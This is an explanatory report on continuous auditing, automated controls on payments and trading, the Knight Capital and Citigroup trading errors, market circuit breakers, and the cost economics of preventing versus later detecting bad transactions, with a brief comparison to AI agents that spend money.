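CPAS only took measurements. Vasarhelyi reserved the term "real-time monitoring" for systems that could also interrupt a process or change it while it was running. He and his colleagues experimented with a "black box" of auditors' rules that every transaction would pass through, which would have been close to validation. Basic questions remained, such as which rules should be allowed to interrupt a transaction and when a suspicious one was worth the cost of investigating.

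### What a check on one payment misses

Suppose a manager who may approve purchases of up to $1,000 wants $3,600 worth of chairs, and places four orders of $900 in one week. A program that tests each order against the limit will accept all four. Vasarhelyi recommended keeping statistics on approvals to catch this, since four orders just under the limit in one week look unusual.

Checks inside one program can also miss errors that arise between programs. Companies often run sales, payroll and purchasing on separate systems that feed the general ledger. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) explains that business software typically lacks checks for inconsistencies in data passing from one system to another, because the transfer happens outside its control. A separate audit program can compare the data in both systems.

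Automation had also removed some informal checks. A supervisor signing sales invoices that a clerk had worked out by hand might notice a very strange one. Vasarhelyi called this the "sniff test" and pointed out that it disappears when a device records the sale. In 1996 he could only hope that software would eventually recognise unusual transactions that no programmer had anticipated.

Prompt correction also makes the next day's tests more accurate. Suppose a company normally buys $100,000 of supplies a day, and its program flags any day when purchases are more than 10% above the average of the previous five days. On Monday, a faulty price list starts adding $15,000 a day.

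| Day | Recorded purchases | Expected, if nobody corrects the error | Excess | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $115,000 | $100,000 | 15.0% | Yes |
| Tuesday | $115,000 | $103,000 | 11.7% | Yes |
| Wednesday | $115,000 | $106,000 | 8.5% | No |

By Wednesday the program no longer flags the error, because its expected amount is based on the uncorrected figures. If someone corrects each day's figure before the next test, the expected amount stays at $100,000 and the alarm continues until the price list is fixed. An auditor who compares this year's figures with last year's uncorrected ones has the same problem, with a much longer delay.

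### The Siemens pilot

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US-listed companies' external auditors to sign off on the controls behind the financial statements. This was difficult for Siemens, the German engineering group. According to *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), each audit of a site's business software took almost 70 person-days, and the company estimated that it could audit each site only once every two years.

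In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe a pilot in Siemens' US IT audit department. They built a separate system that could read data from the company's business software but not change it. Such a system can check every day, for example, whether the software still requires a second approval for large payments. If someone has switched that requirement off, the auditors find out the next day instead of up to two years later. But because the system has read-only access, it can't switch the requirement back on or hold the payments made in the meantime.

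Walker reports that the team first thought it could automate 25% of the audit steps, but ended up automating 68%. Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's work can be turned into formal rules. The increase came partly from redesigning the audit, because the team could automate some manual steps only after splitting off the parts that needed judgement. The team expected some of the remaining 32% to become unnecessary, because a daily test gives stronger evidence than an occasional one.

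These percentages count audit steps and don't show how many errors the system found or missed. They come from people who were developing the method, including Vasarhelyi.

Walker also calculates that the automation would save Siemens $53.4 million in the first year and $271 million over five years. The calculation uses an annual cost of $80 million, a one-off price of $1 million for the system and no running costs. Walker also assumes that automating 68% of the steps saves 68% of the money. That is very optimistic, since the steps that still need a person are probably the slow ones, and someone has to investigate the alarms.

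### Too many alarms

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a day and its tests flag 1% of them, or 100. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the auditors need almost 17 hours a day, or two full-time people, even if every payment is fine. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes how such "alarm floods" can incapacitate an internal audit department. An auditor who has found nothing in the last 300 alarms is also likely to read the next one less carefully.

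At Siemens, the team arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each type to the person responsible for it. If one wrong setting causes 50 alarms, a hierarchy can group them under a single heading. Other researchers have proposed combining the evidence from several tests, so that a payment that looks slightly odd in three ways ranks above one that looks odd in only one way.

A false alarm raised after a supplier has been paid can't delay the payment, so companies can run more sensitive tests after payment than before it, as long as they have people to read the results.

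### How many companies use it?

*Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) reports that half of the firms that answered a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey used some continuous auditing techniques, and most of the others planned to start soon. Ten years after the survey, *Transferring Continuous Auditing to the Digital Age* (Kiesow, Schomaker and Thomas, 2016) reviewed 94 articles and concluded that fully implemented systems were still rare.

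Both can be true, because a firm that runs one duplicate search every month could count itself as a user in the survey. Firms can also easily report plans. Kiesow and colleagues found that the widespread adoption people had predicted after Sarbanes-Oxley never happened. Even in the research literature, they counted 17 uses of embedded audit modules, of which only 5 were implementations, and 14 uses of separate monitoring layers like the one at Siemens, of which only 6 were implementations. These implementations were often prototypes. Only six of the 94 articles were experimental studies, so there was also little evidence of how well the method worked.

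Many audit departments still seem to lack the basic skills for continuous auditing. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025) surveyed 405 audit leaders in late 2024. In the results published by AuditBoard (2025), an audit software company, 74% named continuous monitoring as one of the most important technology skills for the future, but only 28% reported high or advanced use of data analytics. These figures don't measure continuous auditing directly, but a department that rarely analyses data is unlikely to audit continuously.

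A 2026 survey of 253 information-security leaders found a similar gap, according to BriefGlance's *85% of Firms Rethink GRC as Resource Strains Mount*. Ninety-five percent of their organisations had automated some of their risk and compliance work, and four percent had automated all of it. The survey wasn't about financial controls, so its figures are only a loose guide.

AI could make the tests easier to write and the alarms easier to sort. Gartner (2026), a research firm, reports that audit departments that have got AI working well detect anomalies faster. But it found that heads of audit had little confidence in meeting their AI goals for the year. The obstacles included poor data and a shortage of technical skills, which would hold back older kinds of automated testing too.

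### The cost of starting

Before CPAS could test a system, someone had to describe in equations how that system was supposed to behave. This knowledge was scattered among manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, although Vasarhelyi's team had expected to get it by interviewing experts. Some of it could be found only by watching the system run. Few people checked whether the resulting rules were right. Vasarhelyi thought the first audit would probably cost more than a traditional one. The rules also needed maintenance whenever the system changed.

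The audit chief at AEP, an American electricity company, told the magazine CFO that its continuous auditing programme took about three years to achieve much success. With a team of eight, he preferred to use the programme for low-risk work, such as repeating an old audit of supplier payments, and to send people to look at new risks like data privacy. This is a sensible use of a small team, but it means the daily tests cover the areas where AEP least expects to find anything new.

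Some departments also have fewer people to do the initial work. In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18% of 373 internal auditors said their department had lost staff in 2025, compared with 11% the year before.

### Independence and override

An auditor whose program can block payments shares responsibility for them. National audit offices had the same problem with pre-audit. Vasarhelyi's plan for monitoring controls also gave auditors considerable responsibility, because it involved them in designing, operating and changing the controls they would later have to judge. The IIA's guide instead has managers design and run the monitoring, while auditors test whether it works. The read-only access at Siemens also protects the auditors' independence, but it leaves them unable to stop anything.

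A manager with enough authority can also weaken the system by overriding a control, raising the threshold for an alarm or telling a subordinate to ignore the alarm. Vasarhelyi recommended recording how often people override the standard controls. Walker added that the logs should be on a separate server, and that a system's administrator shouldn't be the person who reviews its logs. Otherwise the administrator can make a bad change and delete the evidence.

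These precautions work better against a department manager than against the people at the top. At McKesson & Robbins, the president would have been among those receiving the most serious alarms. A system like CPAS would also have used the company's own reports, in which the false sales and purchases balanced. It could have shown years before the treasurer noticed that the crude drug business never produced any cash, but only if someone had thought to write that test.

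## How do markets stop trading programs that go wrong?

Brokers and exchanges rely mainly on automatic limits, which block an order before it reaches the market if it is too large, too far from the current price, or more than the trader can afford. If bad orders get through, someone can switch off the program, and the exchange can pause trading or sometimes cancel completed trades. A daily test like those at AT&T and Siemens would come too late, because a faulty trading program can bring a company close to bankruptcy in under an hour.

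### Too fast to watch

Until the early 2000s, people handled most orders on US exchanges by telephone and on paper. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) explains that everyone who passed an order along could compare it with the market price and perhaps notice a clerical error. By 2009, a handful of high-frequency trading firms accounted for an estimated 70% of trading in US shares, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010).

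The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The exposure is the order rate times the value of each order times the time until someone stops the program. More alert staff can shorten that time, but only a limit on the total value of orders caps the exposure.

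Automated trading is the closest precedent for AI agents that spend money, because in both cases software commits money faster than a person can approve each transaction. A malfunction can bring a trading firm close to bankruptcy so quickly that the Chicago Fed had difficulty finding comparable cases in other industries.

### The Market Access Rule

Before 2010, some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code. The broker was legally responsible for every order, but under an arrangement known as "naked" access, it checked none of them in advance and might not know what the customer was trading.

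The SEC ended this practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Brokers now have to test orders before sending them to the market. One test compares a customer's total trading with a credit limit. Suppose a fund with a $50 million limit has bought $30 million of shares and has another $15 million of orders waiting. A new $10 million order would take the total to $55 million, so the broker's computer should refuse it. The broker also needs a limit for the whole firm. Other tests check for mistakes, such as an order with a strange price or size, or a burst of duplicates.

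The broker must control these limits itself so that a customer cannot raise its own limit whenever it blocks a trade, but the broker can hand control of some limits to a customer that is also a registered broker. The rule also requires surveillance staff to receive reports of completed trades immediately, which adds a detective control to the preventive ones.

The rule leaves the size of the limits to each broker, whose chief executive certifies once a year that the controls comply. Brokers and trading firms have a reason to test orders less, because every test causes a slight delay. Among the trading firms that told the Chicago Fed they built their own systems, most used fewer tests on some strategies to save time.

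### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after most of the Market Access Rule took effect, it lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which could now keep sending orders indefinitely.

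In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30. After that, 212 customer orders activated the old code, and the router began sending millions of orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router didn't receive that record.

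Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

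The trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would have let almost all of them through. The problem was visible only in the total, as it was when the manager split one purchase of chairs into four.

| Control | What Knight had | Likely effect if it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the market opened | 97 emails that nobody acted on | Could have prevented the whole incident |
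| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None that was adequate | Would have stopped each order once it was complete |
| Limit on the position in the account | $2 million, with no automatic block | Would have stopped the router within seconds |
| Limit on price | 9.5% from the market price, but not for orders received before the opening | Little, since many prices moved by less than that |
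| Automatic shutdown after losses | Only for some strategies of one trading group | Would have capped the loss, at a level depending on the setting |

The $2 million limit was on the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating. Knight's positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost at once. Some orders already at the exchanges might still have gone through. But Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate even a $10 million position would have cost it only around $700,000. The account also held trades from other sources, so a hard limit might sometimes have blocked those by mistake.

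Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, so the order was for 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600.

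The trader checked the value in only one box, and the data feed for that box was down. The program used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

The program then opened a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other UK regulator that supervised the firm, counts 65 warnings from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 came from soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading all the warnings. A last window showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked OK.

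The hard blocks had stopped $248 billion. They applied to any single stock in the order worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. Missing data and closed markets stopped another $7 billion. Other automatic controls suspended $163 billion after selling had begun, which left about $25 billion free to trade.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before the trader noticed something wrong on a risk screen and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. A broad European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. It might have lost much more if the trader hadn't chosen a program that spread the sales over the whole day.

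The people monitoring the trading helped very little. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software had filtered out most of the alerts it should have received. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London.

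A hard block works even if the trader is tired, hurried or misled by a wrong number on the screen, while a warning works only if someone reads it and takes it seriously, which is unlikely when 646 appear at once. But a hard block also stops genuine trades above the limit, so companies tend to set it high. After the incident, Citigroup gave London the same $4 billion limit as New York, which is 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. Under that limit, adding an extra zero to the intended order, making it $580 million, would probably still bring up only warnings. A much lower limit would have caused problems too, because the client trade behind the mistake was worth more than $1 billion.

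Controls can also weaken over time. One of Citigroup's automatic controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

A correct refusal can cause losses too. In 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares through before the closing auction ended. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. In one of Gray's transactions, the two halves of a transfer succeed or fail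 together. Nothing linked Citigroup's two orders in this way, although they were meant to cancel each other out.

### What the exchange can do

Exchanges add their own limits because they can't assume that every broker's limits will work. In 2012, the Chicago Fed interviewed people across the industry and found that every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control trading program, as had two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money. One firm had a second incident because its fix for the first introduced a bug.

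Some brokers relied entirely on the exchange to catch bad orders. This is risky because exchanges see only part of a firm's trading. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a faulty program that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a large position. A firm that trades on several exchanges through several brokers may have a total position that no single exchange or broker can see.

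A price band blocks trades too far from the recent price. US exchanges introduced the current bands in 2013, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the market fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. For most large companies, the band for most of the day extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every US exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market after a fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 share index.

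These rules would have stopped only part of Knight's trading. Its orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, and some of those moves may have been too gradual to reach a price band. In the other 79 stocks, the router could probably have kept sending orders.

A kill switch instead cuts off one trader, program or firm while everyone else continues to trade. It can also cancel orders that are still waiting, but it can't undo completed trades. Unless it is linked to a limit, someone has to decide to use it. Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

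Exchanges can cancel trades that are clearly erroneous, usually because the price was far from normal. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from their level just before the crash. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to keep the rest, even though everyone knew they were mistakes. The people on the other side had traded in good faith at plausible prices, and many had presumably traded again since.

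### Do pauses calm the market?

A pause in trading gives people time to find a faulty program and work out what a share is worth. But if traders expect a pause, they may rush to sell before it starts, which would cause the fall in prices it was meant to prevent. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found evidence that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a share could move in a day, accelerated as they approached the upper limit. The evidence for the same effect near the lower limit was weak, although regulators worry most about panic selling.

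*Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) examines the Tel Aviv market during the crash of October 1987. Trading halts and price limits smoothed the price swings around the crash but didn't reduce the overall fall.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that the pauses US exchanges introduced after the flash crash interrupted price trends and helped traders settle on a price. However, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose after the pauses.

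On this evidence, pauses don't reliably calm a market. They may still be worth having against a faulty program, because panic isn't what drives its trades and the pause gives its owner five minutes to switch it off. None of the three studies measured that benefit separately.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Most share trading goes through a limited number of regulated venues, which can all stop trading a share at once and can cancel some trades. An AI agent could pay hundreds of businesses in an afternoon by card, bank transfer and stablecoin, and no single organisation could pause or reverse all those payments. Shares also have a public price that a program can use to detect a strange order, but there is no such price for a consultant's report or a set of handmade chairs.

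Some exchanges don't cancel trades made at extreme prices. On 21 November 2026, bitcoin briefly fell to about $17,000 on the Canadian-dollar market of Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, 71% below its US-dollar price (Cole, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*). Kraken let the trades stand, saying its platform had processed the orders correctly.

Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, thinks autonomous AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can use. The spending cap in the Market Access Rule should be easier to apply to these agents than price bands or cancellation, because a bank can enforce a cap on one agent's payments without a market price or an exchange's cooperation.

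## When does preventing a bad transaction cost less than finding it later?

Prevention is usually cheaper when lost money is hard to recover and refusing a good payment does little harm. Later detection is usually cheaper when most of the money can be recovered, or when bad payments are so rare that most of the payments an advance check refuses are good. A short formula gives the point at which the cheaper option changes, but the result can change if fraudsters learn the rule or the company has misestimated the rates.

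### The cost per payment

Suppose a company can test each payment before it goes out, or search for bad payments afterwards. The figures here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Share of payments that are bad | 0.1% |
| *a* | Share of good payments that the prior check refuses | 1% |
| *F* | Cost of refusing a good payment | $5 |
| *d* | Share of bad payments that the prior check stops | 80% |
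| *L* | Loss from a bad payment | $1,000 |
| *e* | Share of bad payments that the later search finds | 90% |
| *r* | Share of the money recovered from the payments it finds | Varies |

The later search finds more because it can also use information that arrives after the payment. The average costs per payment are:

Prior check: checking cost + (1 − *b*)·*a*·*F* + *b*·(1 − *d*)·*L*

Later detection: checking cost + *b*·*L*·(1 − *e*·*r*)

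With the prior check, false refusals cost 99.9% × 1% × $5, or about $0.05 per payment. Missed bad payments cost 0.1% × 20% × $1,000, or $0.20. The total is about $0.25 plus the cost of checking. With no control, the company would lose $1.00 per payment.

If the company recovers half the money it finds missing, later detection costs $0.55. If it recovers 95%, the cost is about $0.15. Assuming that checking costs the same either way, the two methods break even when

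*r* = [*d* − (1 − *b*)·*a*·*F* / (*b*·*L*)] / *e* = (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 83%.

Real recovery rates fall on both sides of this. Richmond had recovered about 97% of the value of its duplicate payments before the auditors started looking, although most of that was one wire transfer. Victims' banks in Britain recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims for authorised fraud. At that rate, later detection in the example would cost $0.86. The case for prevention is stronger for fraud than for mistakes, because an honest supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, while a criminal moves the money on.

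If the company recovers half the money, prevention is cheaper only while a false refusal costs less than about $35. The refusal rate can also be much higher than 1%. When one British bank began asking customers to use a card reader, completed payments fell by about 10 percentage points. If a check stopped 10% of good payments and each false refusal cost $5, prevention would cost about $0.70 per payment, and later detection would be cheaper.

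The formula treats each loss as a single event, although a faulty program can repeat one until someone stops it, as Knight's did.

### Are the checking costs really equal?

Preventing a bad transaction costs about as much as finding it later if the same program runs either before payment or that night, but the costs are very different if someone checks only after a complaint.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compares inspecting every restaurant for fire sprinklers with checking for them only after a fire. Each check costs $500, but a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1% chance of fire, so checking afterward costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Restaurants still install sprinklers, because they cost $2,000 and a restaurant without them faces a 4% chance of having to pay $100,000 in damages. Random inspections would cost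 less than inspecting every restaurant, but Shavell finds that checking after a fire would still cost less, because installing sprinklers reduces the number of fires to investigate, while inspections have to continue even when restaurants comply.

The same reasoning explains much of the trouble with checking vouchers by hand. If a clerk spends $2 worth of time checking each payment in the example, the check costs more than the $1 it could save. Checking only the one payment in 1,000 that turns out to be bad would cost an average of a fifth of a cent across all payments. A program that checks every payment for one cent each removes most of this difference. Waiting for complaints works only if someone notices the harm and reports it, and a supplier who has received the same $10,000 twice may keep quiet.

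Later searches also raise false alarms, and the formula leaves out their cost. If a search flags 1% of good payments and each flagged payment takes $5 of staff time to investigate, later detection costs another 5 cents per good payment. The break-even recovery rate then rises from 83% to 89%.

### Twelve refusals for each bad payment stopped

Of the million payments in the example, 1,000 are bad and 999,000 are good. The prior check stops 800 of the bad ones and refuses 9,990 of the good ones. So although it accepts 99% of good payments, it refuses about 12 of them for every bad one it stops.

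This is a base-rate effect, and card fraud scores have the same problem because fraud is rare. If only one payment in 10,000 were bad, the same check would refuse about 125 good payments for each bad one.

The check can still be worth having. In the example, the 9,990 false refusals cost about $50,000, while the 800 bad payments would have cost $800,000. But if one payment in 10,000 is bad, prevention costs $0.07 per payment, while finding bad payments later and recovering half the money costs $0.055. If fewer than about one payment in 16,000 is bad, the check costs more than having no control.

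### When is a payment suspicious enough to refuse?

Let *p* be the probability that a particular payment is bad, and let *N* be the net loss from allowing a bad one, after whatever the company expects to recover. Refusing the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*F*, because the refusal is a mistake if the payment is good. Allowing it has an expected cost of *p*·*N*. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

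*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*).

| Payment | *F* | *N* | Refuse if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 invoice, nothing recoverable | $5 | $1,000 | 0.5% |
| $1,000 invoice, 90% found later and half of that recovered | $5 | $550 | 0.9% |
| $1,000 invoice, 90% found later and 95% of that recovered | $5 | $145 | 3.3% |
| $20 purchase, nothing recoverable | $5 | $20 | 20% |
| $1,000 in wages, nothing recoverable, and a refusal costs $200 | $200 | $1,000 | 17% |

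It can therefore make sense to refuse a large payment that is 99% likely to be fine and allow a small one that is 15% likely to be fraudulent. The old floor limits on card purchases were a crude version of the same calculation.

A payment flagged by the check in the example has about a 7% chance of being bad, which is well above every threshold for the $1,000 invoice. But this is an average, and a company can still waste money by refusing the least suspicious of these payments. Suppose a stricter check stops 50 more bad payments per million payments but also refuses 20,000 more good ones. It saves $50,000 in losses but costs $100,000 in refusals, because only about 0.25% of the extra refusals are correct, which is below the 0.5% threshold.

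To use the threshold, the company needs to know the probability of fraud. Many fraud programs produce a score instead, and a score of 90 out of 100 might correspond to a 5% chance of fraud. To convert scores into probabilities, someone has to compare past scores with what happened afterwards. The data for this are incomplete, because if the program refused a payment and the customer gave up, nobody finds out whether the payment was good.

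### Two checks that miss the same thing

A company can also search afterwards for bad payments that the prior check missed. If this search still finds 90% of them and the company recovers half of that money, losses from missed payments fall from 20 cents to 11 cents. The search is worthwhile if it costs less than 9 cents per payment.

This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which they often don't. If both compare invoice numbers within one supplier's account, both will miss a duplicate entered under another supplier. If the later search finds only 30% of what the earlier check missed, it saves 3 cents, and if it repeats the same test on the same data, it saves nothing. A cheap second check that uses different information, such as a warehouse count or a phone call to the supplier, may be worth more than a sophisticated one that reads the same records.

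### Rates that differ from one payment to the next

A company rarely knows *b*, *a* or *d* well, because it doesn't see the frauds it misses. If it thinks its prior check stops 80% of bad payments but the true figure is 60%, prevention costs $0.45 instead of $0.25, and the break-even recovery rate falls to about 61%.

Even a correct average can mislead. The 0.1% rate could come from two very different groups of suppliers:

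| | Known suppliers | New suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments | 90% | 10% |
| Share that are bad | 0.01% | 0.91% |
| Cost per payment with a prior check | $0.07 | $1.87 |
| Cost per payment with later detection, half recovered | $0.055 | $5.01 |

If the company checks only new suppliers in advance and searches the rest later, its average cost is about $0.24, barely less than the $0.25 for checking everyone in advance. But it refuses only about 990 good payments per million instead of 9,990 and still stops 728 bad ones, which is fewer than two false refusals for each bad payment stopped.

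*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes the same problem for governments. A regulator who can't tell dangerous activities from safe ones has to set one standard based on the average risk, so the safest people take too much care and the most dangerous take too little.

### Checking only some claims

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied when to check what someone reports about their own finances. An investor funds a business but can't see how much it earned without paying for an audit. If the audit decision follows a fixed rule, the best contract looks like a loan. The business pays a fixed amount, and the investor audits it only when it says it can't pay in full. A business that has paid doesn't need an audit, since its owner had nothing to gain by exaggerating the profits.

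Insurance with a deductible works in a similar way. Nobody files claims for small losses, so the insurer doesn't pay to verify them.

Townsend then showed that checking low reports at random can be better than checking all of them, because the threat of an audit may be enough to keep people honest. Suppose an employee could claim $100 in false expenses. If an auditor checks the claim, the employee has to repay the $100 and pay a $400 penalty. False claims lose the employee money on average as long as the company audits more than one claim in five. If an audit costs $10, the average cost per claim drops from $10 to about $2.

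The saving depends on the penalty. If the company can collect only $100, it has to audit more than half the claims. The saving also depends on the accuracy of the audits, which Townsend assumed were perfect. With the $400 penalty and auditors who miss half the false claims they check, the company has to audit more than 40% of all claims. Random audits reduce honest mistakes only if the threat of an audit makes people more careful.

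### Deterrence

Some people won't attempt a fraud if they expect to be caught, but the formula keeps the share of bad payments the same whatever the company does. Becker's paper *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats offending as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time some other way. The number of offences therefore falls if either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises.

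The strength of a deterrent is roughly the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $1,000. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine mostly transfers money from one person to another. If offenders cared only about the expected cost, a government could save money by catching very few people and fining them enormous amounts.

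Becker gives reasons why this may not work. Juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive. Studies of seven serious crimes in US states also found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments in the data. The finding could also mean they don't think much about a punishment they consider unlikely.

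Becker also argued that the best number of offences is generally not zero, because at some point catching one more offender costs more than the harm it prevents. The refusal threshold likewise implies that the best number of bad payments is generally not zero.

In the example where half the money is recovered, later detection would cost as little as prevention if the fear of discovery reduced bad payments by about 55%. A reduction that large is more plausible for employees, whom the company can identify and dismiss, than for a stranger using a stolen card from another country.

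A prior check deters people too, since it makes fraud less profitable. But if a refusal only stops the payment, the fraudster can try again. If the check stops 80% of bad payments, a fraudster who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Blocking the account after two or three refusals helps, but it also locks out some honest customers who mistyped something.

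### Fraudsters who learn the rule

Offenders can also switch to a different offence if one becomes harder, as Becker notes. Others keep their transactions just under a known limit, as card thieves did with floor limits.

If fraudsters adapt until the prior check in the example stops only 20% of bad payments, prevention costs $0.85 instead of $0.25. Once the check stops less than about half of bad payments, it is cheaper to find them later and recover half the money. The plan to check only new suppliers is particularly vulnerable, because a criminal can send an invoice in a known supplier's name with a different account number.

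Keeping a rule secret or varying it at random makes it harder for fraudsters to learn, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to understand why a payment failed. Fraudsters can also evade later audits by hiding what they know the auditors look for. Typing mistakes aren't attempts to evade a rule, so a fixed rule against duplicates or misplaced decimal points should keep catching them for as long as the company's systems stay the same.

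### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

A company can choose its own checks, but a government that wants banks or suppliers to be careful has to influence their choices. It can impose safety rules in advance or make them pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches using four factors.

Whether prevention costs less depends partly on who knows more about the risk. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an exposed live wire. If the government doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on it, it can wait for an injury, which is evidence of the danger. Similarly, an office knows whether it wanted 10 chairs or 100, and no regulator could write that into a rule. But a bank may see that 40 unrelated customers have just sent money to the same new account, which none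 of them can know. This favours a check by the bank before the next payment.

Another factor is whether the person responsible can pay. Suppose someone can gain $50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, which is more than the gain. If the law makes people pay only when harm occurs, someone with less than $500 will still do it, because their expected loss is less than $50. If the law imposes a $100 fine for the act itself, having $50 to lose is enough to deter them. If they have nothing, no fine will work, and the remaining options are prevention and prison.

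Insurance doesn't fully solve this. In an example from *The judgment proof problem* (1986), a person buys $100,000 of liability insurance, and seven-tenths of the premium covers $70,000 of liability that they wouldn't have had to pay without insurance. They may reasonably buy less insurance, or none.

The other two factors are the chance that the person responsible will escape a lawsuit and the administrative cost of each method. Liability can look cheap to administer because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, but it has little effect on someone nobody can find.

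Most payment fraudsters are hard to find and unlikely to repay much, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Banks are easy to find, have money, and can stop the payment, which is a good argument for making them refund victims, as Britain now does.

### Using both

In Shavell's 1983 model, people consider only the damages they expect to pay. If someone could cause $10,000 of harm, has $4,000, and faces a 50% chance of being sued, they act as if the harm were $2,000. A minimum standard of care partly corrects this. People who present a larger risk and have enough to lose will take more care than the standard requires, so the government can set it lower than it would without liability. But if lawsuits are very unlikely or most people have almost nothing to lose, nobody does more than the minimum, and liability adds nothing.

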